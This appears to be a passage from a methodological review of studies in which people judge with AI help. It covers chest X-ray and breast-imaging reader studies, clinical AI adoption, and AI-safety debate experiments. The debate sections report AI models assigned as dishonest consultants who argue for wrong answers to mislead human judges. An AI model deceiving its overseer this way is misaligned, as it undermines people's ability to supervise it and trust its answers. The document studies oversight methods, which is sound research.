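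Many researchers also misread results that were not significant. In 16 studies, they presented the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the two conditions were equivalent. Others suggested that their study had been too small, or pointed to other benefits. The Van Dyke result shows why a nonsignificant difference doesn't establish equivalence. Its interval runs from very close to zero to 0.088, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with one large enough to matter to patients.

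Researchers need a noninferiority test to show that a new condition is not much worse than the old one. They decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Hillis and Schartz work through an example in which the acceptable loss is 0.03 in AUC and the new condition is truly better by 0.02. The true difference is then 0.05 from the limit, so the study needs as many judges and cases as one designed to detect a difference of 0.05. If the two conditions were equal, the distance would be only 0.03 and the study would have to be larger.

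## AI help for radiologists in experiments and in clinics

Radiologists have had computer assistants for longer than most professions, so there are both careful experiments on AI help in radiology and records of what happened when clinics adopted it. Two papers analyse the same large experiment, in which radiologists judged the chest X-rays of 324 patients with and without AI predictions. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examines which of 140 participating radiologists benefit. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines why the full group of 227 gained so little on average.

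For each patient, a radiologist gave the probability of each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The AI, a model called CheXpert, gave probabilities for the same findings. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. If the specialists' average was 95% and a radiologist answered 70%, the error was 25 percentage points.

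### Memory, order and washout periods

It is hard to compare how a radiologist reads the same scan with and without AI help, because the first reading can influence the second. The researchers used several designs, each with a different weakness.

Of the 140 radiologists, 107 each read 60 cases, all of them only once, so they could not be influenced by remembering an earlier reading. They got AI predictions for a quarter of the cases, the patient's clinical history for a quarter, both for a quarter and neither for the rest, in random order. But each radiologist's assisted and unassisted cases came from different patients, so chance differences between the cases add noise to that person's measured benefit.

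The other 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, making 240 readings each. Differences in case difficulty therefore don't bias the comparison between conditions, but memory could. A radiologist who has already seen the AI's prediction may use it in the "unassisted" reading, and one who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it. Either would make the effect of assistance look smaller than it is. To reduce this risk, the researchers left a washout period of at least two weeks between sessions and randomised the order of the conditions.

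Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the washout worked. In the second session, radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction if it was on the screen, but not if they had seen it only in the first session. As a further precaution, 35 more radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then read them again with it. Because the unassisted reading came first, the AI's prediction couldn't influence it, but any benefit from the AI can't be separated from the benefit of a second look.

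Order can matter even when no case repeats, because people learn the task or get tired. The radiologists got faster as they became used to the software, though not more accurate. Random ordering spreads such changes evenly over the conditions. Agarwal and colleagues also ran an analysis using only the first block of cases each radiologist read, before any other condition could influence them. The estimated effect of AI was statistically indistinguishable from the main result, but its standard error was 1.8 points instead of 0.4, because this analysis used far fewer readings and compared different people with each other.

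In a competition in China, 111 radiologists read 50 chest X-rays alone and then 50 different ones with AI (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*). Typical scores rose from 597 to 619 out of 700, and the time taken fell from 55 minutes to 32. Guo and colleagues credit the AI, but in the second half the radiologists also had more practice and read different X-rays. Experts had tried to make the two sets equally hard, and the number of abnormalities did not differ significantly between them. Still, the p-value below 0.001 shows only that radiologists did better in the second half, and a larger sample would not show why. Giving half of the radiologists the AI first, and swapping the two sets of X-rays, would have separated the effect of the AI from the effects of practice and different X-rays.

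### No average gain, and harm when the AI is wrong

The AI in the large experiment had a higher AUC than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their answers moved about 18% closer to those predictions, but their average error did not fall. On the two main findings that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, AI predictions raised the error by 0.3 points from 22.6 (standard error 0.4). The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 0.5 points to an increase of 1.1, so a large average benefit is very unlikely. As in an MRMC analysis, the standard errors allow for variation among both radiologists and patients.

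The result depends more on how the correct answer is defined. The main analysis rounds the specialists' average to "present" or "absent". If the average is left as a probability, AI reduces the error by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.3. If the correct answer is instead the majority view of other participants who saw only the X-ray, AI raises the error by 1.9 points, with a standard error of 0.4, and the AI beats only 48% of the radiologists. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because any help that changes how radiologists usually answer will move them away from their unassisted colleagues. Experiments that take the correct answer from people similar to those being tested will therefore tend to underrate the assistant.

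An average near zero can also hide large effects in both directions. Yu and colleagues grouped the judgments by how far the AI's prediction was from the specialists' average.

| Error in the AI's prediction (points) | Improvement in radiologists' error with AI (points) |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

Small AI errors were by far the most common. The first row covers 176,130 judgments of single findings, while the last row, with a 95% interval from −24.3 to −9.4, covers only 371. Radiologists did worse when the AI overstated a probability than when it understated one by the same amount. Each row compares assisted with unassisted judgments, so the harm in the lower rows comes from the AI. But X-rays that badly mislead the AI may also be ones on which radiologists are easily swayed. Yu and colleagues suggest separating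 the effect of the AI's error from that of the X-ray by showing people predictions that the experimenter has set artificially.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing benefit to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own impression, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, and the radiologist and the AI each estimate a 60% chance of it from the same faint shadow. If the two estimates contain exactly the same information, the correct probability is still 60%, but a radiologist who combines them as independent evidence gets 93%.

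Agarwal and colleagues prove that the first mistake, giving the AI too little weight, cannot do harm on its own. A radiologist who weighs their own evidence correctly still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. Double counting can make a decision worse, which fits the data, where AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when its prediction was intermediate. Human overseers could easily double count too when they and their AI assistant read the same document.

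### How much radiologists differ in what they gain

Averaged over all 15 findings, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.295 points to a gain of 1.440. Their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

With only 60 patients per radiologist, some of this variation is luck. A radiologist who happened to get easy cases with AI and hard ones without it will appear to have benefited a lot. Yu and colleagues corrected for this with a technique called shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards the group average and pulls the noisiest estimates furthest:

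shrunken estimate = (V × own estimate + s² × group average) / (V + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the radiologist's own estimate, and V is the variance of the true effects between radiologists. The researchers can't observe V directly. The raw estimates vary because of both true differences and noise, so the researchers estimate V by subtracting the average s² from the variance of the raw estimates.

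Suppose the group average is 0.1 and V is 0.25. A radiologist with an apparent gain of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.5 gets a shrunken estimate of 1.05, halfway between the apparent gain and the average. If the standard error is 1, the same apparent gain shrinks to 0.48.

Shrinkage gives a sensible estimate of each person's effect, but the shrunken estimates vary less across people than the true effects do, and the raw estimates vary more. Someone planning a new study should therefore use V, which is twice the judge-by-condition variance in the general formula for an assistance effect, rather than the variance of either set of estimates.

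Yu and colleagues also divided the radiologists at the median benefit. The upper half gained 0.47 points on average and the lower half lost 0.36, a difference with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁴. Sorting people by a result and then comparing the groups on the same result always produces a difference, so this p-value is not evidence that radiologists differ. The split is still useful as a benchmark, because even a perfect way of predicting who benefits would separate the two halves by only about 0.83 points.

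Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not detectably predict which radiologists benefited from AI help. The researchers fitted a model with these three predictors to half the radiologists and used it to predict who in the other half would benefit, then repeated this with the halves swapped. The radiologists with the higher predicted benefit gained 0.07 points and the others gained 0.09. Both figures have 95% intervals of about 0.3 points either way, so a modest relationship is still possible.

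### Do weaker radiologists gain more?

Weaker radiologists have more room to improve and so might benefit most from AI help, but regression to the mean can exaggerate their measured benefit. The benefit is the unassisted error minus the assisted error, so bad luck on the unassisted readings raises a radiologist's measured error and measured benefit by the same amount. Their luck will probably be closer to normal on the assisted readings, which looks like improvement.

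The size of the illusion depends on how much of the measured variation is noise. If skill and benefit are really unrelated, a regression of benefit on unassisted error has an expected slope of

noise variance / (variance of true errors + noise variance)

Suppose radiologists' true errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The slope is then 1 / (2.25 + 1), or 0.31, even though skill doesn't affect the benefit.

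To demonstrate the problem, Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure skill and benefit. They got a slope of 0.309, which became 0.357 after a standard correction for noise in the measure of skill. Both were highly significant. Taken at face value, the corrected slope means a radiologist with 10 points more error gains 3.6 points more from AI.

For each case, they then measured the benefit on that case and the radiologist's skill on all the others, so that luck on one reading could not affect both measurements. The slope was no longer significantly different from zero. Radiologists who were better without AI were still better with it.

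Oversight researchers can make the same mistake. If they rank judges by unassisted accuracy and measure the gain on the same questions, they will tend to find that the weakest judges gained most, even if the assistant is useless.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain every such finding. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that AI helped less experienced readers in particular. Grouping readers by experience avoids this error because their years of work don't depend on luck in the test cases. The studies' results may differ from those of the chest X-ray experiment because they used different tasks or AI systems, or because they were smaller.

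A newer analysis suggests that skill does matter once confidence is taken into account. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used all 227 radiologists, kept the cases separate, and measured each radiologist's accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more.

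People plausibly use advice better when they know how often they are wrong, but the evidence is fragile. Neither relationship is significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and the one for confidence narrowly misses significance if every radiologist counts equally (p = 0.054). Martin also allows for correlation only within radiologists, so the p-values support only a claim about new radiologists reading these same patients' X-rays.

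### A higher AUC without significantly higher accuracy

The choice of measure also affects whether assistance seems to work. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read 258 ultrasound examinations, half of which showed cancers. They read every case without AI and then, after two weeks, with software that some of the researchers had helped develop. Average AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953 (p = 0.002 using the OR method). Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

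These results are compatible because the AUC and accuracy are calculated from different answers. The AUC uses the radiologists' scores for each case, from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant), while accuracy uses their separate decisions about whether to recommend further investigation.

AI help can raise a radiologist's AUC without changing any decisions. Suppose a radiologist gives two cancers scores of 10 and 60 and two benign lesions scores of −40 and 20, and recommends investigation for anything above zero. Three of the four decisions are correct. The cancer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a cancer and a benign lesion, so the AUC is 0.75. If AI help raises the first cancer's score from 10 to 30, the AUC becomes 1, but the decisions stay the same because that score was already above zero.

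In the actual study, the radiologists also changed how readily they recommended investigation, and they did not all change in the same direction.

| Judge | Change in AUC | Change in sensitivity (points) | Change in specificity (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 6.2 | −11.6 | −2.7 |
| 2 | 0.024 | −2.3 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 2.4 | −3.1 | −0.4 |
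| 5 | 0.051 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.8 | 11.6 | 6.2 |

AUC rose for all six radiologists, and the average gain was about twice the standard deviation of the gains. Accuracy fell for two of them, and its average gain was slightly smaller than the standard deviation. With only six radiologists, an effect this inconsistent has to be large to reach statistical significance. The paper gives a 95% interval of −2.4 to 11.9 for the average accuracy gain of 4.8 points, but an interval that wide corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19, which is not the p-value the paper reports.

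The AI alone classified 225 of the 258 cases correctly, or 87%, which is better than the radiologists did with its help. By Kwon and colleagues' counts, its help lowered the radiologists' accuracy on the 33 cases it got wrong by almost 10 points, from 45% to 36%. The radiologists' accuracy on the other 225 must have risen by 7 points, from 84% to 91%. If the AI had been right on only half the cases, the same gains and losses would have lowered their overall accuracy by about a point.

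Every radiologist read the cases without AI first, so some of the improvement may come from practice or memory. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the fixed order prevents AI advice from influencing the unassisted readings.

### What the FDA asks for

Companies often run reader studies like this one to get a product cleared for sale in the United States. Marra (2024), in *G4 & the balanced metric family*, summarises the FDA's recommendations from the viewpoint of a statistician at GE Healthcare, a medical device maker. The FDA often recommends an MRMC study with as many readers as possible. It prefers a fully crossed design but accepts nested ones. Researchers compare readers' answers with a reference standard, which often comes from experts other than the readers. The FDA recommends the AUC as the main measure, and companies may report others alongside it.

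Marra objects that the AUC doesn't measure how often a positive or negative verdict is correct, and proposes a measure that combines those two rates with sensitivity and specificity. That measure would be misleading in a study like Kwon's, because the share of positive verdicts that are correct depends heavily on the proportion of cases that are positive. It is safer to report sensitivity and specificity and then calculate what they imply for the patients a clinic sees.

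### Enriched case sets and behaviour in the laboratory

Researchers call a case set enriched when they have added extra positive cases. They usually have to add them. Screening programmes find roughly five cancers per thousand women, so a study would need about 26,000 ordinary examinations to include 129 cancers, the number in Kwon's study. If six radiologists read each examination twice, they would make over 300,000 readings.

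Enrichment makes the experiment affordable, but it also raises the share of positive verdicts that are correct. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, that share is 90% when half the cases are positive, but only about 4% when five in a thousand are. A small loss of specificity that hardly matters in the experiment could therefore send thousands of healthy women for more tests in real screening.

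Judges may also behave differently when positive cases are common. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted known cancers into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancers are rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them there, but only 12% when they read the same cases in an enriched set that was half cancers. An assistant that catches missed cancers would help less in the enriched set, and one that raises many false alarms would do less harm.

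Even with the same mix of cases, people may try less hard or take different risks when no patient depends on the answer. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, David Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine radiologists to reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic. The radiologists had done better on average in the clinic, and had differed less from one another.

Claims that AI outperforms doctors can depend on how the doctors' performance was measured. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI had a higher AUC than radiologists in reader studies, 0.87 against 0.81 for ordinary digital mammograms. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original clinical decisions instead, the two performed about equally.

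Not every study finds a gap between laboratory and clinic. Agarwal and colleagues compared their participants with the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients at Stanford. Each group disagreed with the specialists on 19.4% of judgments about the two main findings.

### What happened in clinics

Computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, provides the clearest reason for caution about relying on reader studies. It reached American clinics in the late 1990s after promising early studies. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no significant rise in the number of cancers found.

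These radiologists may still have been learning to use an early version of the software. Constance Lehman and colleagues examined more than 600,000 later mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand examinations both with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it. Neither study assigned the software at random, so clinics that used it may have differed in other ways, but a large benefit would probably still have appeared in the results.

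Modern AI is much more accurate, and reader studies of it show promising results. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of multi-reader, multi-case studies in cancer imaging, in which AI help raised sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. But there were concerns about bias in half of those studies, and many used enriched case sets. None of the 21 studies in their own review measured patient outcomes, and 18 were retrospective.

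Radiologists' use of an assistant can also change after an experiment would have ended. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half and others almost none, so the large differences between judges persist in real work. Patient mortality did not change. Growing agreement with the AI could mean that radiologists had learned when to trust it or had stopped checking, and agreement rates alone can't show which.

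The best evidence of a benefit in practice comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women in a screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that the AI scored each mammogram in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those scoring 10, with the AI's output as decision support.

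An early analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the difference as just short of significance (p = 0.052). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports the later results, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase, while their reading workload fell by 44%.

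Some of the additional cancers found with AI might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next appointment and include cancers that the screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse. Sensitivity rose significantly, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5%.

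MASAI is good evidence that this way of organising screening works, but it cannot isolate the effect of AI on a radiologist's judgment. The AI also decided which mammograms got a second reader, and that alone could account for some of the extra cancers detected. With tens of thousands of women in each group, chance differences between cases largely average out, but the trial's size is less reassuring than it looks because all the readings come from the radiologists of one screening programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, notes that support for increased detection comes from one randomised trial, in one country, with one AI system.

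## Two debate experiments on reading-comprehension questions

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a long story. They found that showing the workers one argument for each of two answers did not make them more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments and again found no gain, even though they used the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot.

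In both set-ups, judges could look at the story and ignore the arguments. The next two experiments hid the story from the judges, and in both, debate beat consultancy by about 10 percentage points. Later debate studies follow their pattern, so we should check how well the results would hold for new judges and new questions.

### Human debaters and hidden stories

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University: 12 undergraduates from the debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with a background in legal argument. All of them both debated and judged. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers used science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters, and kept only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds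 with the story but that unhurried readers got right. The judge had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Judges almost always began by rating the two answers about equally likely, unlike people in later experiments who already held a view.

In each round, each debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge then commented or asked questions, gave a probability for each answer, and chose whether to continue. A consultant had twice the space, so judges could see the same total length of argument per round in both conditions.

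Judges competed on a score equal to the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who answered 50–50 and stopped immediately would score −1. In two of the four conditions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
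| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy is significant by a proportion test (p = 0.04), but there was no detectable difference between AI debate and AI consultancy. Michael and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 being a poor liar. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but dishonest AI consultants did so only 13% of the time, and judges did worse when the AI argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one.

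Judges scored better than they would have by tossing a coin only in human debate. Judges in the other conditions were right about three quarters of the time, but the points they lost for long sessions and confident mistakes cancelled out the benefit. A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 5%, for example, loses 4.3 points.

### What the proportion test ignores

The reported percentages correspond to 130 right answers in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. The proportion test compares these totals as if 250 different people had each judged one unrelated question. Even on that assumption, the result is fragile. If one more debate had ended in a wrong answer, p would have risen from 0.04 to 0.06, and a standard error 4% larger would have pushed p above 0.05.

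The real sessions shared judges, stories and debaters. The 19 participants judged 413 sessions, or about 22 each. The human debates covered only about 54 stories, with roughly three debates per story and sometimes more than one on the same question. Usually two or three people read a story and then argued all the sessions about it. If one of them was an unusually good liar, several judges would make more mistakes, and the story would seem harder than it was. Michael and colleagues never let anyone judge two questions about the same story, which kept judges from carrying information from one question to another.

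The conditions also ran at different times. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers introduced consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July, and the participants changed over those months. A larger sample would not remove this problem, just as it would not in the Chinese chest X-ray competition, where the AI always came second. The researchers could have avoided it by randomly assigning sessions to conditions over the same period.

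Feedback also makes the results harder to interpret. After every session the judge learned the correct answer, and the group met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong and share tactics, such as asking a consultant for the text surrounding a quotation. Michael and colleagues wanted to see how debate works between skilled players, and feedback is a sensible way to train them. But a judge's results in later sessions then depend on earlier ones, and judges who attended the same meeting may have picked up the same habits. When the regular meetings began, the participants had plenty of practice with debates but were still learning how to handle consultants, which could have exaggerated the advantage of debate. Real overseers may also get no such feedback, because nobody may know the right answer.

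Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions were not independent, and they report two checks in an appendix. The first compares the variance of the judges' results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) within stories with the variance overall. If the story largely determined the outcome, the variance would be much lower within stories than overall. But the two were close. In human debates the variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall, and in human consultancies it was 0.19 within stories and 0.20 overall. Comparisons within questions gave similar figures.

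This is weak reassurance because, with an average of 1.45 debates per question, fewer than 50 questions had a second debate to compare with the first. The within-question variance for debates, 0.15, therefore has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. The data are compatible with the question having no effect or a large one.

The second check is a mixed-effects model with random intercepts and slopes for judges. It estimates that a typical judge is right about 86% of the time in human debate and 75% in human consultancy, and the difference remains just significant (p = 0.0487). The model properly accounts for repeated judgments by the same judge, but it has no term for stories, questions or debaters, so the result generalizes only to new judges hearing the same people argue about the same stories.

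The model also gives a better estimate than the raw scores of how much the judges differed. The top two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, and the top half of the judges each got at least 90% right. Some of that is luck, since a judge with a true accuracy of 84% has about a 4% chance of getting 18 in a row. In the model, judges one standard deviation below the average are right in about 79% of human debates, and judges one standard deviation above it are right in about 90%. For AI consultancy the range is about 52% to 97%, but this estimate is very rough because there were only about four sessions per judge.

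### AI debaters and a balanced design

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same type of question but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Sessions lasted three rounds, and transcripts had the same word limit in debate and consultancy.

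The human experiment had four conditions. In static debate the judge read a finished transcript, and in interactive debate the judge could comment between rounds. Consultancy also had static and interactive versions, but in the static one an AI model questioned the consultant on the judge's behalf.

Twenty-one judges worked through 47 questions, each about a different story. A Latin square, which rotates the conditions to balance them across judges and questions, determined which judges saw each question in each condition. This produced 953 judgments, about 238 per condition and five per question in each condition. Judges received no feedback during the test, and all four conditions ran over the same four weeks, which avoided two of the problems in the earlier experiment.

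Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). Khan and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals for each condition. The p-values are about what one would expect from a test that treats all the judgments as independent.

In a balanced design, such a test can err in either direction. It is too cautious in counting general differences in difficulty between questions as noise, because these cancel when every question appears in every condition. But it also understates the noise from questions that suit one condition better than the other, such as those whose answer is hard to prove with a quotation. With five judgments per question in each condition, the second error outweighs the first if the question-by-condition variance is more than a quarter of the general variance between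 questions. The same trade-off applies to judges. The static result would hold with a somewhat larger standard error, but the interactive result has almost no margin.

Seven smaller experiments that Khan and colleagues ran before the main test give better evidence that the finding extends to new questions. Each used 16 or 32 new questions. Debate was more accurate than consultancy in every experiment that compared them, and accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all seven. The researchers changed models, prompts and word limits as they went, so these are not exact replications, and the judges came from the same small panel. Still, a lucky choice of 47 questions is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

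Khan and colleagues measured the 60% accuracy of unaided judges in a later experiment, with 24 other questions and 480 judgments. These judges saw only the question and the two answers. If unaided accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for new questions would run from roughly 51% to 69%, about twice as wide as an interval calculated from the number of judgments alone. Even the top of this range is far below 88%, so debate clearly conveys useful information about a story the judge has not read.

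Debate's advantage over consultancy is harder to interpret, because in a debate the judge hears both sides and the two sides also answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two effects using an AI judge and a "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but the consultants do not debate. In that experiment, most of debate's gain over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. On easier questions the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with one consultant. On harder questions the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%.

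### How filtering changes the judges

Khan and colleagues started with 30 people whom a recruitment platform had selected for fluent English and strong reasoning. The recruits spent a week training on 24 easier questions with feedback, then a week answering 24 hard questions without it. The researchers dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they rated as poor, which left 21 people.

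The researchers chose the judges without using correct answers, because an overseer of a very capable AI might not have any. When they checked afterwards, ranking people by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

The filtering used separate questions, so it doesn't bias the 88% as an estimate of accuracy for people selected in the same way, but the estimate applies only to such people. An organisation that screens and trains its overseers may want that estimate, but it should not expect the same accuracy from the 30 people who first applied.

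Filtering also makes the judges more alike. If applicants' true accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a perfect filter removes the lowest 30%, average accuracy rises by about 4 points and the variance between judges falls by half. Real filters are less precise and have smaller effects, but a researcher who uses variances from a filtered panel to plan a study of ordinary workers will probably recruit too few.

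Screening out careless judges would narrow the gap between debate and consultancy if dishonest consultants easily mislead them, but widen it if they mainly have trouble following two competing arguments. Giving the rejected applicants a small part of the test would show which is the case.

Among the 21 who remained, accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the sessions with dishonest consultants, where some judges did much worse than others. Part of the difference is due to chance, because each judge had about 23 debates but only about 11 dishonest consultancies, and scores near 100% vary less than scores near 50%. If all the judges were equally good, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points over 23 debates at 88% accuracy, and about 14 points over 11 consultancies at, say, 65%.

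### When every judge gets a different debate

In an interactive debate, the judge's questions influence what the debaters write next, so another judge with the same reading-comprehension question would get a different debate. Radiologists, by contrast, can all read the same scan. If a debate judge makes a mistake, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the judge reasoned badly or the honest debater missed the best quotation.

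Khan and colleagues could have avoided this in their static conditions but chose to generate a new transcript for each judge there too. When they pooled several judges' answers to the same question, accuracy in debate rose as high as 98% with six votes. Because each judge had read a different transcript, they could not tell whether pooling corrected the mistakes of individual judges or of individual debates. In the first case an overseer should hire more judges for each debate, while in the second it may be enough to run the debate again.

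The general formula for the variance of an assistance effect needs one more part to describe this, for how helpful a particular transcript is compared with others on the same case in the same condition. Take J judges and K cases, with N readings in each condition. Each judge works equally in both conditions but sees a case only once, as in Khan and colleagues' design, so the judge-by-case variance does not cancel. If every reading has its own transcript, then

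variance of the effect = 2 × [ judge-by-condition / J + case-by-condition / K + (judge-by-case + transcript + residual) / N ]

where each name stands for the variance of that part. If all the judges in a condition share one fixed transcript per case, then

variance of the effect = 2 × [ judge-by-condition / J + (case-by-condition + transcript) / K + (judge-by-case + residual) / N ]

Sharing transcripts moves the transcript variance from the last term to the middle one, where only more cases can reduce it.

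A made-up example with the dimensions of Khan and colleagues' experiment has J = 21, K = 47 and N = 238. Suppose the judge-by-condition variance is 0.0025, the case-by-condition variance is 0.01, the transcript variance is 0.03, and the judge-by-case and residual variances add up to 0.09. The standard error is then 4.1 points with a new transcript for each reading and 5.2 points with one shared transcript per case. A 10-point advantage for debate would be significant with new transcripts (z = 2.4) but would narrowly miss significance with one shared transcript per case (z = 1.9). With two shared transcripts per case and condition, each read by half the judges, the standard error is 4.5 points.

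But when several judges share a transcript, it can serve as a case, as a scan does in radiology, so radiology's crossed designs can be used again. With at least two transcripts per question, an analyst can also separate the quality of the debate from the difficulty of the question. Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment already had part of this structure, because three workers judged each question in each condition, and those who saw arguments saw the same ones.

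Judges who read shared transcripts cannot ask questions, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. When Michael and colleagues piloted debates without any input from the judge, basic confusions went unanswered, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. Khan and colleagues, however, found the same accuracy in static and interactive debate, so shared transcripts are a reasonable choice for AI debates of a fixed length. Consultancy is different because a judge's main defence against a dishonest consultant is to ask for the missing evidence. The comparison between debate and consultancy gave a weaker result in the interactive setting than in the static one, although debate did equally well in both. This suggests that judges gained something from questioning the consultant themselves.

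Human debaters are a further random factor. If D people share the arguing equally, both versions of the formula gain a term inside the brackets, debater-by-condition / D. This term accounts for debaters whose relative skill differs between conditions, such as someone who is very persuasive as an unopposed consultant but ordinary in a debate. Adding judges or questions does not reduce it. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, D was at most 19, and the debaters were the same people as the judges.

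An experiment with a single AI debater has no such term, because the debater is a fixed factor. The choice of model still affects the results. When Khan and colleagues tried two less persuasive AI models, judges were less accurate in debate but were misled less often by dishonest consultants. A newer model could therefore change judges' accuracy in both debate and consultancy, as well as the gap between the two.

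### What a reanalysis would need

New York University's archive holds the first experiment's records under the title *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (2023). A reanalysis that treats both judges and stories as random effects would need one row per session, listing the judge, the story, the question, the debaters and their sides, the condition, the date and the judge's final probabilities. The checks in the appendix use the identities of judges, stories and questions, so the researchers must have recorded those.

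The model would extend the one in the appendix. It would let accuracy vary by condition for each story as well as each judge, and add terms for questions within stories and for debaters. An analyst could then repeat the comparison using only sessions from June onwards, when debate and consultancy were both running.

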